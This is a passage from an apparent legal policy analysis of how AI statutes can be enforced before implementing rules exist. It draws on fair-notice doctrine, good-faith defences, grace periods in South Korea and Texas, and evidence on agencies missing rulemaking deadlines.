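*LabMD* also limits what an authority can do with orders before the rules are finished. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that most of the FTC's data-security settlements contained similar language and were now in doubt. An order to "test adequately" would only repeat the statute, whereas an order to test the next model's ability to help design biological weapons, using a named method, would give the developer notice and the court something to enforce. An authority could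 build up a body of such specific orders in the meantime, though each would directly bind only one company.

### Workplace safety without specific standards

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created an agency, OSHA, to write and enforce workplace safety standards. It also requires employers to keep their workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, Congress apparently saw that OSHA could not write standards for every kind of work, and meant this general duty clause to protect workers where no standard existed.

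To prove a breach, according to the legal news site Mondaq, OSHA must show that the workplace contained a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious physical harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. If a standard specifically addresses the hazard, OSHA must use that standard instead.

OSHA's general duty clause covers only recognised hazards, which answers much of the fair-notice objection. An employer cannot easily claim surprise when OSHA has proved that the employer or its industry already knew of the danger. OSHA normally proves this with scientific literature or industry documents, as LHSFNA's *A Guide to OSHA's General Duty Clause* explains. The requirement of a feasible remedy protects employers from punishment for dangers they could do nothing about. OSHA has used the clause against combustible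 dust and diacetyl, a chemical used in flavourings, when it had no standard for either. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* adds that heavier use of the clause may lead OSHA to write a standard.

However, OSHA issues fewer than 1,000 citations a year under the clause, compared with more than 61,000 for breaches of standards. (The number was higher in the past. Abrams (2016) gives roughly 1,600 for the 2010 fiscal year.) Some of the difference arises because, by law, the clause applies only where no standard does. But LHSFNA also blames the four requirements, which are hard to prove and which employers often contest.

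OSHA's enforcement on heat shows the difficulty. The agency carried out about 7,000 heat-related inspections between April 2022 and December 2024 but issued only 60 heat citations under the clause, according to Postal Times. These figures suggest that OSHA rarely felt able to bring a case, although many of the workplaces it inspected may have been safe.

In one case that OSHA did bring, a 60-year-old roofer had died from complications of heat stroke in August 2012. An independent commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations overturned the citation because the heat index had not reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart and OSHA had not proved that the work was strenuous, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*. It is well known that heat can kill, but OSHA had no standard for how much was too much. It proposed one in August 2024, and the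 proposal was still on its list of unfinished rules in autumn 2025, according to the compliance firm J. J. Keller.

A similar clause for AI would work best against dangers that developers already discuss. If a developer has warned in its own safety documents that its models might help someone make a biological weapon, it can hardly deny recognising the hazard. The clause would work less well against new dangers, and it could reward an industry for not looking for them. The parties would also argue over what is feasible. A developer might say that no known method reliably removes a dangerous ability from a model, and a judge would then have to decide whether delaying the release counts as a feasible remedy.

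### Crimes and speech

Courts demand more clarity from criminal laws because a conviction has more serious consequences. Judges may not convict someone by adopting an interpretation that was "unexpected and indefensible" given earlier law. If executives could be imprisoned under the Model Testing Act for inadequate testing, they would have a much stronger fair-notice defence in month 25 than a company facing a modest fine.

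Courts also require laws that restrict speech to be clearer. People who cannot tell what a law prohibits may stay silent to be safe, so a vague law can suppress speech that it does not prohibit. In *Fox*, the lower court had found that broadcasters had to choose between dropping controversial programmes and risking huge fines. Laws on what an AI model may say, or on what its developer must publish, can raise this concern more directly than a duty to test.

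But developers do not automatically win such challenges. A California law requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok model, challenged the law on constitutional grounds. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land.

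European courts apply the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects but does not require legislators to define every term. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that required member states to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence", which it did not define. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive because national legal systems already used the concept. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, held in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals can be expected to take special care over the risks of their work. On this reasoning, a provider with no risk-management process could not plausibly claim that Article 9 of the AI Act had surprised it. A large fine for choosing one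 respectable method over another would be harder to justify while harmonised standards are missing.

### Suing before the law applies

A company can ask a court to block a law before its application date, but the judge must then assess the law without a concrete breach. This makes vagueness harder to prove, because a business law that is unclear in some cases usually still covers some conduct clearly. To have the law suspended during the case, the company must also show that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair.

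Waiting to sue can weaken a company's claim that a law will cause it immediate harm. Minnesota enacted a ban on AI technology that creates fake nude images on 7 May 2026, effective 1 August. xAI, which has also sued Colorado over its AI law, filed suit on 27 July and requested an emergency order two days later. In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied that request on 31 July because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September the judge also declined to suspend the law for the rest of the case. He again cited the delay and found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the right to free speech, according to MLex's *xAI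 loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

A company that waits for overdue rules before suing takes a similar risk. It would have a better excuse than xAI, especially if the agency kept promising to publish the rules soon, because xAI's complaint did not depend on missing rules. But judges may still hold the delay against the company. In the privacy case, the California Court of Appeal remarked on the Chamber of Commerce's nine-month wait.

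### How typical AI duties would fare

AI duties vary widely in how much a company can learn from the statutory text alone. The table gives the likely result in an American court if the penalty is civil and the agency has issued no rules or guidance.

| Duty | What is clear | What a developer could dispute | A fine before the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report a safety incident within 72 hours | The time limit | What counts as an incident and when the clock starts | Likely to stand for an obvious incident |
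| Publish a safety framework | Whether the developer has published one | How detailed it must be | Likely to stand if the developer published nothing |
| Use reasonable care | That gross carelessness is a breach | Which precautions a careful developer takes | Likely to stand only for serious failures |
| Avoid unacceptable risk | Very little | How to measure the risk and how much is acceptable | Unlikely to stand except in extreme cases |

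The reporting duty is the easiest to enforce, and a legislature can remove most of the remaining doubt by listing the incidents that must be reported and counting the deadline from when the developer learns of one. A duty to publish is nearly as clear, though a developer might challenge it as compelled speech. A developer can also easily satisfy it with a document that contains very little, but this is not a problem of fair notice.

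Reasonable care is vaguer, but courts have long applied it in negligence cases. The Eleventh Circuit traced the FTC's data-security duty to the law of negligence. Judges usually ask what a careful person in the same trade would have done, which is harder to answer in a young industry with few settled practices. The Model Testing Act's duty to test "adequately" is a similar standard.

A duty to avoid unacceptable risk is harder to defend because it concerns a result rather than the developer's conduct. A developer could take every known precaution and still not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A court might uphold a fine if the developer released a model after its own tests showed that the model would help almost anyone build a biological weapon. For less extreme cases, the legislature would have to say which harms matter and what to weigh them against, as Congress did for unfair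 practices. It could, for example, prohibit releasing a model that creates a substantial risk of mass casualties that feasible precautions would have prevented. That duty would be much closer to one of reasonable care.

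## Good-faith defences, safe harbours and enforcement grace periods

A company whose fair-notice argument fails can still avoid a penalty if the legislature or the authority has allowed for wrong guesses about what the law requires. There are six ways to do this, and people often call any of them a "safe harbour".

A good-faith defence protects someone who broke a duty while following an honest and reasonable reading of it. California's SB 53 has a version for statements a developer makes in good faith. A defence of reliance on official guidance is narrower, because the company must have followed something the authority issued. A safe harbour in the strict sense is specified conduct that the law treats as compliance, whatever the company's motives. A notice-and-cure provision requires the authority to warn a company and give it time to fix a violation before suing. A grace period suspends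 penalties for everyone until a certain date. With enforcement discretion, an authority states that it will not pursue some violations for now.

| Device | Who is protected | Against whom | What the company must prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good-faith defence | A company that misread the duty | Whoever the statute names, often only those seeking penalties | That its reading was reasonable and, usually, honest |
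| Reliance on official guidance | A company that followed the guidance | The regulator and, if the statute provides, private plaintiffs | That it knew of the guidance, followed it and trusted it |
| Safe harbour | Anyone who does what the law lists | Everyone who can enforce the duty | That it did what the law lists |
| Notice and cure | A company that repairs its violation | Usually the regulator alone | That it fixed the problem in time |
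| Grace period | Everyone under the duty | Usually the regulator alone | When the conduct took place |
| Enforcement discretion | Everyone the statement covers | The authority that made the statement | That the statement covers its conduct |

A change of administration threatens some of these protections more than others. An authority cannot cancel a protection that the legislature wrote into the statute, but it can usually withdraw a grace period or chance to cure that its predecessor announced on its own initiative. The Colorado attorney general's statement on enforcing that state's AI law and the European Commission's leniency for companies that sign its code of practice are both promises of this weaker kind.

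### Wrong but reasonable readings

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires American companies to tell consumers when a credit report leads to "adverse action", which includes an "increase" in the price of insurance. The insurer Safeco did not notify new customers whom it charged more than its best rates, reasoning that a customer's first price cannot be an increase.

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007, reproduced by FindLaw), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading but still ruled for Safeco. Under the statute, a company that breaks the law carelessly owes consumers compensation for actual harm. A company that breaks it "willfully" can owe each consumer $100 to $1,000 without proof of harm, plus punitive damages. The Court held that recklessness counts as wilful, but that a company is reckless only if its reading was objectively unreasonable, meaning that it ran a much greater risk of breaking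 the law than a merely careless reader would have run (passage quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2007).

Safeco's reading passed this test. The statute did not specify what an increase should be measured from, and a trial judge had found Safeco's answer convincing. No federal appeals court had ruled on the point, and the FTC had issued no authoritative guidance. An FTC staff member had taken the opposite view in a letter, but wrote there that it was informal and not binding on the commission.

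The lack of guidance therefore helped Safeco, and a company in a rulemaking gap is usually in the same position. But it removed only the extra liability for wilful violations, so a consumer who could prove careless harm could still claim compensation. It would not protect a developer under the Model Testing Act, which allows fines whether or not the breach was wilful.

The most controversial part of *Safeco* is a footnote in which the Supreme Court wrote that if the statute's text and the available guidance allow more than one reasonable reading, companies that adopt one of them are not reckless, "whatever their subjective intent may have been". The lower court had wanted to know how the companies arrived at their readings, and would have excused a company that "diligently and in good faith" tried to comply.

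Taken literally, this protects a company that never read the statute. In *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services* (2012), a company supplied a bank with reports on loan applicants' properties. It believed that the credit-reporting law did not cover its business. Fuges, an applicant, argued that the company could not claim a reasonable interpretation because it had not interpreted the law before she sued. The Third Circuit ruled for the company because a reasonable reader could have read the law as the company did.

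### What the company believed

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). The False Claims Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money, and it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, often pay pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. Whistleblowers accused the pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway of selling drugs at a discount to most cash customers while reporting their full retail prices. Safeway, for example, charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108.

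"Usual and customary" could reasonably mean the retail price, and the lower court thought that was enough to clear the companies, whatever they believed at the time. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, an advocacy group, says defence lawyers had commonly argued in recent years that ambiguity protected their clients even when evidence showed the clients knew they were doing wrong.

The justices unanimously disagreed. Under the False Claims Act, a company acts knowingly if it knows its claim is false, is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and avoids checking, or is aware of such a risk and submits the claim anyway. All three depend on what the company thought when it made the claim, not on an interpretation of the law that its lawyers devised afterwards.

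In the opinion, Justice Thomas illustrates this with a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver cannot tell from the sign alone what speed is reasonable. But if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 mph is too fast, and all the other cars are going 48, the driver can hardly claim that someone else might have thought 80 acceptable. The whistleblowers had similar evidence. A company that manages drug benefits had told both chains in 2006 that the phrase referred to discounted prices, and SuperValu executives had described their discount scheme in emails as a "stealthy approach". The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the companies had submitted false claims, and it accepted that an honest misreading might have been forgivable.

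The Court distinguished *Safeco* mainly because the two statutes use different words. It also denied that *Safeco* had created a purely objective safe harbour, but left open whether a company's beliefs matter under the credit-reporting law. A legislature drafting an AI statute should therefore not expect "wilfully" or "knowingly" to settle which readings of the law count as a defence. It can state whether an honest but unreasonable reading is a defence, and whether a reasonable reading that the company didn't believe is one.

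### Two defences in wage law

The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 is an example of more careful drafting. In 1946 the Supreme Court had ruled that employers owed wages for the time workers spent walking to their posts inside a factory. Workers soon sued for nearly $6 billion in back pay, and Congress responded by limiting claims under the minimum wage and overtime laws. Two of the Act's provisions protect employers who tried to comply.

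Under section 10, an employer escapes all liability if it proves that it acted in good faith and that it relied on and followed a written ruling or interpretation from the Administrator of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. A settled enforcement practice of the division also counts. The defence holds even if the Administrator later withdraws the interpretation or a court declares it invalid, and it applies to claims by employees as well as the government.

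Good-faith defences matter when administrations change. In 2006 the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division issued an opinion letter stating that typical mortgage loan officers had no right to overtime. It withdrew the letter in 2010, under a new president, but employers that had relied on it remained protected for the years before the withdrawal. The Supreme Court mentioned this protection in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), when it held that the department could change its interpretation without notice and comment.

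The conditions are strict, though. The employer must rely on the Administrator, so a local inspector's assurance is not enough. It must also have followed the guidance exactly, and it loses the defence if it knew of something that should have made it ask further questions. Section 10 offers no protection when there is no guidance to rely on, which may be the case during a rulemaking gap.

The section 11 defence is available even without guidance. Employees who win a wage claim normally receive their unpaid wages plus an equal sum as "liquidated damages". A court may reduce or cancel the liquidated damages if the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it was obeying the law. An employer that owes $1 million in wages could therefore have its total bill cut from $2 million to as little as the $1 million in wages.

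Unlike *Safeco*, section 11 requires honesty as well as a reasonable reading. In *Reich v. Southern New England Telecommunications* (1997), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, also expected an employer to take active steps to find out what the law required. A company like the one in *Fuges*, accused of never having considered the statute before the lawsuit, would struggle to meet that standard.

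### Health plans that had to comply before the rules

American health-plan regulators have used a similar idea when statutes took effect before their rules. A 2008 mental health parity statute bars health plans that cover mental illness and addiction from limiting that care more tightly than medical care. It applied to plan years beginning after 3 October 2009, but the three departments responsible did not publish rules until 2 February 2010. Those rules applied to plan years starting on or after 1 July 2010.

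In the meantime, the departments said they would take account of good-faith efforts to comply with a reasonable interpretation of the statute. For calendar-year plans, this lasted for all of 2010. They added that their leniency did not prevent patients from suing.

The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021 gave health plans a long list of new duties, many of which applied from January 2022. In August 2021 the departments announced that they would not have rules ready in time for several of these duties, including putting new information on insurance cards and keeping accurate directories of doctors. They told plans to follow a "good faith, reasonable interpretation" of the law until the rules were issued, and set no end date.

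For directories, the departments said they would not treat a plan as non-compliant as long as a patient who relied on a wrong entry paid no more than the in-network price. This is a better design than requiring only good faith, because it protects the patient even while the plan's duty remains unclear.

The same Act also required plans to analyse and document how they applied limits that are hard to express in numbers, such as requiring approval before treatment. Regulators could request these analyses from 10 February 2021, 45 days after the Act became law. The departments reported to Congress in January 2022 that the Labor Department had sent 156 requests and that none of the analyses it had reviewed was sufficient as first submitted. It had also issued 30 initial findings that plans were breaking the parity law.

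These figures come from plans the Labor Department chose to investigate, so they don't give a rate for all plans, and an inadequate document doesn't prove that patients received worse treatment. They are still discouraging, because detailed parity rules had existed for more than ten years. Plans had done better on clearer duties: a 2013 study for the Department of Health and Human Services found that by 2011 most large plans had dropped obvious inequalities such as separate deductibles. Plans still made easily identified changes under the good-faith standard, but years of leniency followed by detailed rules did not produce reliable compliance on matters of judgment.

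The departments issued more rules on the analyses in 2024. In May 2025, after employers challenged those rules in court, the departments announced that they would not enforce the new parts for the time being. They were again relying on enforcement discretion, 16 years after the parity duty first applied.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect together on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, had already announced in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* a grace period of at least one year for fines. Public comments on the draft closed only a month before the Act took effect.

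During the grace period, the ministry will generally defer fact-finding investigations as well as fines, except where there is serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Shin & Kim says the deferral of investigations also covers corrective orders.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000) for failing to tell users about AI or appoint a required local representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry's power to suspend a dangerous service probably matters more to a large company. By deferring investigations, the ministry gives up its best chance to learn how companies are complying before it starts to fine them.

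The duties continue to apply. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses that the ministry has suspended only the sanctions. Before offering an AI product, a company must still check whether it is "high-impact", a category that brings duties such as risk management and user protection. The company must first determine whether the AI is used in a listed area, such as health care, hiring or lending, and then whether its effect is serious enough. Software that ranks job applicants probably meets the second test, even if a manager formally approves each decision, while software that only corrects spelling in applications probably does not.

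Lee advises companies to record their reasons even when they decide a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling, though the answer may take a long time. It can also get free advice from a help desk, which does not issue rulings.

Companies are using the help desk to ask what the Act means. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports that the desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about transparency duties and 117 about which systems are high-impact. One complaint is that the guidelines let companies mark AI-generated material with an invisible watermark but also require them to tell users in words or speech. A law professor quoted in the article wanted the high-impact test clarified in binding law rather than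 in a ministry notice.

The ministry is revising its high-impact guideline. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and has set itself a deadline of the end of June, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, so fines might become possible months before the revised guideline is published. The ministry can avoid that by extending the period, since it promised "at least" a year. Companies would have had more certainty if the grace period had been set to end when the revised guideline was published, with a fixed latest date.

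### Cure and self-testing in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so private plaintiffs cannot bypass notice and cure by suing under the Act, which is the usual weakness of such provisions.

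The attorney general must give a company written notice of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if, within that time, it fixes the violation, states in writing that it has done so, provides supporting documents and changes its internal policies to prevent a repetition. Otherwise, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable. Breaching the written statement also carries a penalty.

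The Act protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. Following NIST's advice does not by itself excuse a violation that someone else discovers, although summaries often describe the Act as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's risk-management framework.

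The Texas defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, whereas *Safeco* discourages them from looking. But NIST wrote its profile as voluntary advice, with more than 200 suggested actions, so companies and courts may disagree about what "substantially complies" means. On its face, the defence also requires a company only to discover the violation, not to repair it. A legislature copying the Texas provision could add a short deadline for repair.

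### A $200 million example

Suppose a state requires employers to notify each job applicant individually when AI plays a "substantial" part in a hiring decision. The maximum fine is $20,000 per decision, and applicants can also sue for $500 each. The rules defining "substantial" are late. One employer uses software to rank applicants but thinks software plays a substantial part only if it rejects people on its own. It makes 1,000 decisions a month for ten months without sending any notices. A court then holds that ranking counts as a substantial part.

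The maximum fine is $200 million (10,000 × $20,000), and the private claims total $5 million. Each row of the table adds one device to these facts.

| Device | Added fact | Maximum fine | Private claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | $200 million | $5 million |
| Good-faith defence to fines | The court finds the employer's reading honest and reasonable | $0 | $5 million |
| Reliance on guidance, as in wage law | The authority's written guidance supported the employer from month 5 to month 9 | $100 million | $2.5 million |
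| Safe harbour | The law accepts a general notice on a recruitment page, and the employer posted one at the start of month 7 | $120 million | $3 million |
| Notice and cure | The employer notifies everyone and changes its process within 60 days | $0 | $5 million |
| Grace period | The law bars fines for decisions in the first six months | $80 million | $5 million |
| Enforcement discretion | The authority promises not to act and keeps its promise | $0 | $5 million |

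The employer could still face the $200 million liability even where the figure given is zero. A court might decide that telling rejected applicants about the software months later doesn't cure the violation, or a new attorney general might abandon the promise and still be able to bring a case over the old decisions. The good-faith defence is safer from a change of government, but the employer won't know whether it works until a judge has ruled on its reading of the law.

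The effect of a grace period depends on its wording. If the law bars fines *for decisions made* in the first six months, the authority can never fine the employer for those 6,000 decisions. If it only bars the authority from *imposing* fines during those months, the authority can fine the employer for all of them from month seven. California's Proposition 24 avoided this problem by limiting enforcement to violations that occurred on or after the date enforcement began.

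A judge could also impose much less than the maximum. At $200 per decision, the total would be $2 million. But the employer's directors and insurers have to consider the maximum, which grows by $20 million for every month the rules are delayed. A small employer that hires ten people faces at most $200,000, so protections of this kind are worth most to companies that make many decisions.

### Careful records or ignorance

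Whether these protections encourage care depends on what a company gains by asking what the law means. Suppose three employers use the same ranking software without giving notice. Employer A studied the statute and recorded an honest, reasonable but mistaken view that notice wasn't required. Employer B never thought about the statute. Employer C's managers ignored their lawyer's written advice that notice was probably required. The table shows the likely result under each test if the law imposed fines only when that test was met.

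| Employer | Objective test, as in *Safeco* | Belief test, as in *SuperValu* | Honesty, reasonable grounds and active steps, as in wage law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, honest memo | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| B, no thought | No fine | Probably no fine | Fine |
| C, ignored its lawyer | No fine | Fine | Fine |

The objective test treats all three alike, so employer A gained nothing from the legal work it paid for. The belief test catches C, but C would have been safer if it had never asked its lawyer. *SuperValu* partly addresses this problem, because a company cannot deliberately avoid checking a risk it already knows about. But someone must prove that the company knew, and there is little evidence if it wrote nothing down.

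There is still a respectable case for the objective test. Judges can apply it by reading the statute and the published guidance, without searching years of emails. Lawyers can advise clients frankly with less fear that a cautious memo will later become the main evidence against the client. These advantages may outweigh the unfairness of protecting B and C when the penalty is small, but probably not when the fine is $200 million.

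The wage-law approach gives the best incentives of the three, but it favours companies that can afford lawyers, and a company can commission a memo that reaches whatever conclusion it wants. The lower court in *Safeco* called such advice "creative lawyering that provides indefensible answers". Requiring reasonable grounds as well as honesty rules out the worst memos. A legislature could help small companies by accepting a one-page explanation, or by protecting anyone who asks the authority a precise question and gets no answer within a set time.

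Records do little good if nobody reads them. American health plans produced poor analyses at first, but because the Labor Department asked for them, it could demand better ones and identify violations. South Korean companies must also document their decisions, but the ministry has deferred most of the investigations that would examine those documents. An authority that doesn't want to fine anyone in the first year can still collect a sample of companies' interpretations and publish the mistakes it finds. This would warn other companies and give the authority better material for its rules.

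The protection should also end at a predictable time. *Safeco* relied partly on the absence of guidance, so a company's reading can become unreasonable once an authority or an appeals court rejects it. A statute can make this clearer by ending the defence a fixed number of days after the rules come out. It can also keep the duty to repair or compensate, as section 11 of the Portal-to-Portal Act does with unpaid wages, so that the public does not bear all the harm from the company's mistake.

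A defence like this would suit the developer that releases a model in month 25 of the Model Testing Act. Before the release, the developer would write down which dangers it tested for, why it chose those tests and what results would have stopped the release. If the agency's rules in month 26 required another test, the developer would have to run it but would not pay a fine for having left it out. A competitor that ran no tests could not use the defence, because no reasonable reading of "test adequately" allows that.

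## Court orders and statutory defaults when an agency is late

Good-faith defences and grace periods help companies during a rulemaking gap, but the gap ends only when the agency issues its rules. Someone harmed by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to act. The legislature can also write a statutory default into the law, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. American lawyers call this a hammer. Court orders usually just set a new deadline. Defaults have a better record, though they can produce hasty rules, and their burden usually falls on companies instead of the agency.

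### How often agencies are late

Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* examines whether agencies met their deadlines in federal rulemakings from the late 1980s to 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 8% of these rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies met it in 27% of those cases. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) reports from the same study that the average rule came out 386 days after its deadline, and the average "significant" rule 508 days after. Other things being equal, a deadline still shortened rulemaking by about 100 days.

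Other counts vary with the deadlines they cover. Government auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, or 76%. R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* counts 1,400 missed out of 2,684 dated deadlines over 20 years, or 52%.

A statutory deadline may make an agency more likely to finish a rule without making it likely to finish on time. In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) studied federal rules proposed over a ten-year period. Agencies were more likely to finish rules that had statutory deadlines, and more likely to announce target dates for them. But those target dates were less accurate than the dates for other rules, because agencies overran them by more. A company that plans around an agency's target date should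 therefore trust that date less when the rule has a statutory deadline.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which overhauled American financial regulation, required nearly 400 rules, about 280 of them by a fixed date. The law firm Davis Polk tracked progress on these rules. The first two rows below use the firm's totals as published by ThinkAdvisor (2012) and beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013), and the others come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2014 and 2016).

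| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Final rule issued, on time or late | No final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 | 149 (75%) |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 172 (62%) |
| End of 2014 | 277 | 176 | 101 (36%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 61 (23%) |

These figures measure the backlog rather than punctuality, because Davis Polk counted late rules as finished. The firm also describes its counts as estimates, which may be why the number of passed deadlines falls slightly. On the eve of the Act's first anniversary, the firm projected that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would miss 54 of the 66 deadlines then due, and the SEC had finished the other 12 rules late, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). Barney Frank, one of the Act's two main authors, noted that agencies faced no statutory penalty for lateness.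 Six years after the Act passed, regulators still had not proposed 32 of the overdue rules.

### Rushed decisions

An agency that meets its deadline may have decided too quickly. The best evidence comes from drug approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has had to review nine out of ten applications on time. It had 12 months for ordinary drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for priority drugs. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the fees.

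Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, approvals piled up just before them, a peak that was absent before 1992. For priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight.

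Carpenter and colleagues then examined the safety records of 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious safety warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suspected that the rush had cut short the final discussions about labels and how to manage known risks.

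The FDA has disputed this research since Carpenter published an earlier version in 2008. The agency found errors in that version, and Carpenter corrected the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he still found serious safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors, added variables they thought it had wrongly left out, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the result, but the objection about missing variables is fair, because a drug with doubtful evidence may take longer to review and also prove more dangerous, even if nobody rushed.

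A separate study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), makes the effect more believable. It looked at informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About 20% of approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, and those drugs had more adverse effects. Approving a drug differs from writing a rule, and faster approval also helps patients who need the drug. Still, the FDA's deadlines had money attached, which most rulemaking deadlines do not, so a legislature that makes a deadline more forceful should expect some loss of care.

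### Asking a court to compel the rule

Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US federal agencies operate, requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The person suing must show that the delay harms them, that the agency is legally required to act, and that it has taken too long.

Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. Congress had told a federal agency to keep certain land in Utah fit for protection as wilderness, and environmental groups complained that the agency was letting off-road vehicles damage it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the agency could choose how to protect the land.

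An overdue rule usually passes that test if the statute orders the agency to write it. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples of wording that failed. One statute said the government "may" prepare a fishery plan. Another provision said agencies "shall continue to review" their environmental procedures, which did not oblige them to finish the review. The Model Testing Act's order to specify the tests within 12 months would pass easily, but a general instruction to promote safe AI would fail.

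To decide whether a delay is unreasonable, most courts use six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable where it threatens health than where it only costs money.
4. The court considers what more important work an order would disrupt.
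5. It also considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

Courts often find delays of more than two or three years unreasonable, but the results are hard to predict. In the TRAC case, which concerned alleged telephone overcharges, the court tolerated a five-year delay. Yet in 1983 the same court had found three years too long for a rule on a dangerous workplace chemical and ordered the agency to propose one within 30 days. Overdue rules on testing AI models for weapons-related abilities would probably count as a health and safety matter, but overdue rules on automated lending might not.

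A statutory deadline makes a suit against a late agency much easier to win, but courts disagree about whether they must order the agency to act once it misses the deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the government had missed a deadline for protecting the habitat of an endangered fish, and it blamed a backlog from a 13-month congressional spending freeze. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered it to act anyway, because the Administrative Procedure Act says courts "shall" compel unlawfully withheld action and "'shall' means shall".

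The D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, still weighs the TRAC factors. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs. The court refused to order the agency to act, because an order would have moved the company that sued to the head of the queue and everyone else back one place. Sylvester (2024) argues for the stricter approach as a way for Congress to keep control of the agencies it creates. The queue argument makes sense for one application among many, but it is weaker for a rule that a whole industry is waiting for. An agency could still object that an order would take staff from other overdue rules.

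### A new date for the same agency

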